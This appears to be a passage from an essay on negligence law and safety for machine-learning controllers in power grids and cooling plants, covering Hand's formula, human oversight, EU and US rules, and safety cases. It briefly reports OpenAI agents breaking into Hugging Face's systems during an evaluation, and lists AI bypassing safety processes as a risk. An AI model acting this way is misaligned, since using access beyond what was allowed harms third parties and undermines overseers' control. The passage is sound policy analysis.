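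In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for iterative deployment because releasing successively more capable systems lets developers learn from real use and gives society time to adapt. One premise is that tests before release always miss something. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this premise in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, writing that no team of testers can draw out a model's full capabilities or risks the way internet users will after release. But he concludes that developers should leave a margin in their safety thresholds for what the testers missed.

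The premise is even stronger for physical plants, given the limits of shadow operation. The harder question is how much harm a mistake does, because a cascade may be over in seconds, whereas a chatbot's developer can often correct a bad answer within days. Learning from release also requires someone to decide in advance what to measure and what result would stop the next release. The argument about learning therefore supports iterative deployment as a staged release with those criteria, but not open-ended deployment.

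Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, recommends supervised pilots as a middle course. Most engineering codes don't cover machine learning, so an engineer who uses it risks a negligence claim, and one who ignores a proven model may hold back better practice. Naser suggests moving such tools from restricted pilots or provisional approvals to wider use, as the car and drug industries do. Some building codes already accept any method shown to be as safe as the prescribed one. He warns that approval in one industry may transfer poorly to another, because engineering projects vary so much in materials, design and local conditions. Likewise, a pilot at one cooling plant is weak evidence of how the same tool would perform at a plant with longer pipes.

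Waiting can also cause harm. *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI*, a guide by the British law firm Cripps, says professionals are currently unlikely to be negligent merely for not using AI. But as AI tools become established in a profession, failing to use a suitable one may increasingly fall below the accepted standard.

*The T.J. Hooper* can also support deployment before verification, because the tug owners lost for failing to adopt a new device. If learned controllers were known to prevent blackouts, a utility that refused to install one might be liable for the same reason. But radio receivers were cheap and already worked. Using the case to defend an unverified controller assumes the benefit that verification would test.

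### Testing the charge with Hand's formula

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, later expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring.

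Suppose testing a grid controller costs $2 million and might prevent a cascade that would cost $3 billion. The table compares the value of testing to everyone affected with its value to an operator that would have to pay only $50 million of the loss.

| Reduction in the chance of a cascade | Value to everyone affected | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $3 million | $50,000 |
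| 0.067 points | $2 million | $33,000 |
| 0.01 points | $0.3 million | $5,000 |

Skipping the test is negligent in the top row and reasonable in the bottom one. The test breaks even if it reduces the probability of a cascade by 0.067 percentage points, or one cascade in every 1,500 deployments. Nobody can measure an effect that small directly. Even showing with 95% confidence that a controller causes a cascade in fewer than one in 1,500 deployments would take about 4,500 complete deployments without one. A court would have to rely on expert estimates, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

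The size of the loss is also uncertain. Blackout costs are heavy-tailed, so raising the assumed maximum loss from $3 billion to $30 billion nearly doubles the average loss.

The operator's column shows why a company might skip a test that is well worth its cost to society. For this operator, the test pays only if it cuts the chance of a cascade by at least 4 percentage points, 60 times the social break-even point. The operator's share might be small because of contracts, a ruling like *Strauss*, or bankruptcy. Strict liability would correct the first two, but not the third. Kierans and colleagues describe a partial answer from the nuclear industry, an American law of 1957 that requires insurance for nuclear accidents and caps liability at the amount available. Victims get paid quickly, but the damage could exceed the cap.

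Treating verification as a single purchase can also mislead. Suppose $0.2 million of the budget pays for measuring delays and checking what happens when actuators reach their limits, and this cuts the probability of a cascade by 0.08. The other $1.8 million cuts it by 0.02. The whole package passes Hand's test. On these figures, though, skipping the first set of checks would be negligent because they prevent $2.4 million in expected losses, while skipping the rest would not be, because it prevents only $0.6 million. A negligence charge is therefore much easier to sustain against a developer who omitted a basic test than against one who stopped short of full verification.

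B should include the cost of delay, because a six-month test also postpones six months of savings. In the top row, this would make the test not worth its cost only if the controller saved more than $2 million a year. At savings of about 10%, as in the Trane trials, the plant would need an energy bill above $20 million a year. Delay costs more if the controller itself prevents cascades. If it cut their chance by 0.1 percentage points a year, six months' delay would cost $1.5 million, raising the total cost of the $2 million test to $3.5 million, more than the test is worth. That benefit is as hard to establish as the risk. A limited pilot reduces the cost of waiting, since the plant collects some of the savings during the test.

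### Why a human supervisor may not be enough

Judge Learned Hand set out his negligence formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. The missing precaution was having a person present, which many AI rules also call for. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest), Htin argues that the mere presence of a person is a poor test of care.

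People trust automation too readily and stop paying attention when it usually works. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier and another way out was marked. In the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. The person supervising the system may then take the blame for its design. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

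Htin says that when an AI detects patterns no person can see, the burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity". Hand's formula then excuses the supervisor, and nobody else has a clear duty. He would therefore divide the duties as follows:

- The company that deploys the system must give supervisors real influence over it. They need displays that show when the AI is outside its training conditions, and practice in handling its failures.
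- The developer must show that the system is robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard.
- Both must monitor the system after release, report failures and near misses to a shared database, and fix known faults.

The monitoring duty suits adaptive controllers best. Htin borrows from the US medical-device regulator, which lets a manufacturer specify in advance how a model will change and how each change will be validated. A cooling controller that retrains could have a similar plan, listing which inputs may change and which checks a new version must pass before it controls the plant. The system would keep learning, but within limits set in advance.

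Htin claims too much when he says a breach of duty would be "mathematically evident" if a deployer skipped these steps to save money and serious harm followed. The formula would still lack the probability of harm. His reporting database would help with common failures, and he expects insurers to gather similar data and reflect it in their premiums. Neither source would provide much evidence about a cascade that has never happened.

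His criticism of nominal oversight is more convincing for systems that change quickly. He cites a proposed California law that would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. An operator has time to approve a new water temperature, but in an emergency as fast as the Iberian cascade, an operator could only approve the controller's limits in advance because there would be no time to approve each action.

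### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes the most explicit duties. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. According to NSPE's summary, the requirements for high-risk systems include continuous risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and robustness, with no exception for lost connections.

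These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Some learned controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that reduces an office building's cooling costs might not qualify, but the same software could if used in a hospital.

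The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how a product caused harm, but the claimant shows that a causal link is likely, the court must presume the link unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The directive compensates only individuals, so a factory that lost a day's production in a blackout could not claim under it.

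The most relevant document in the United States is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it with eight partner agencies in seven countries. *Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment. Under the guidance, owners of critical infrastructure should understand AI's particular risks, check whether there is a good case for using it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The risks listed include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes.

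Most of CISA's examples of AI on the plant floor are advisory, such as detecting failing equipment or recommending actions to operators, but local controllers may run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The guidance associates language models mainly with business networks, away from the equipment. A plaintiff could use these examples to argue that giving a language model direct control of valves departs from recognised practice, although the list is illustrative and does not prohibit other uses.

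Yates writes that the main functional-safety standards, IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and ISA 84, assume deterministic control and don't address drifting models. His point applies mainly to adaptive controllers and frequently updated models because, as Ricque pointed out in the mailing-list discussion, a trained network that stays fixed always gives the same output for the same input.

Voluntary standards can still carry legal weight. Kierans and colleagues argue that because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, a framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can help define what is reasonable. Htin wants compliance with any widely recognised standard to count as initial evidence of due care, and cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow NIST's framework.

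This protection is in some tension with *The T.J. Hooper*. Without a law like the one in Texas, a court could decide that the whole industry's standard was too lax. NIST's framework describes how to manage risk, but a company can complete every step in it without measuring any stability margins, so a complete set of documents would be weak evidence that a control loop is stable.

Enforcement can also punish something other than the decision to deploy. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian more than 20 feet because it had not detected her underneath. According to NSPE, Cruise left the dragging out of a mandatory crash report, which led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine. The charge did not address whether Cruise had tested the manoeuvre.

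### Safety cases as a condition for going further

Some industries require a developer to justify a system before it operates, usually with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the server hall in the previous section, a safety case might claim that the temperature stays below 27 °C. It would cite the proof behind the safety filter, measurements of delay and the results of a staged release. It would also state its assumptions, such as the weakest cooling coil the filter allows for, so that a reviewer could challenge them.

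OpenAI now applies a version of this idea to training its own models. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour.

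On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that the documentation can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

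Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases safety guidelines for AI training"), describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone outside the team writing the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says there that the new requirements slow its releases.

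These rules cover the training and release of general-purpose models, not the control of power stations. They are still relevant to negligence because they show that a company under heavy commercial pressure can stop and ask for evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the cargo owners' case was stronger because at least one tug company had already fitted radios. Help Net Security reports that the precautions involve significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and an estimated 20% increase in the computing needed for monitored activity. A defendant could argue that a small controls company cannot afford the same precautions. American rules of evidence also generally prevent a plaintiff from using OpenAI's later precautions to prove that OpenAI's earlier conduct was negligent.

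Everyone who can veto a run works for OpenAI, although its guidelines also give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety case. The rules for aviation software are stricter. Kierans and colleagues note that its developers must document their work throughout the software's life so that government regulators can audit it, and that they face legal consequences if they fail to comply.
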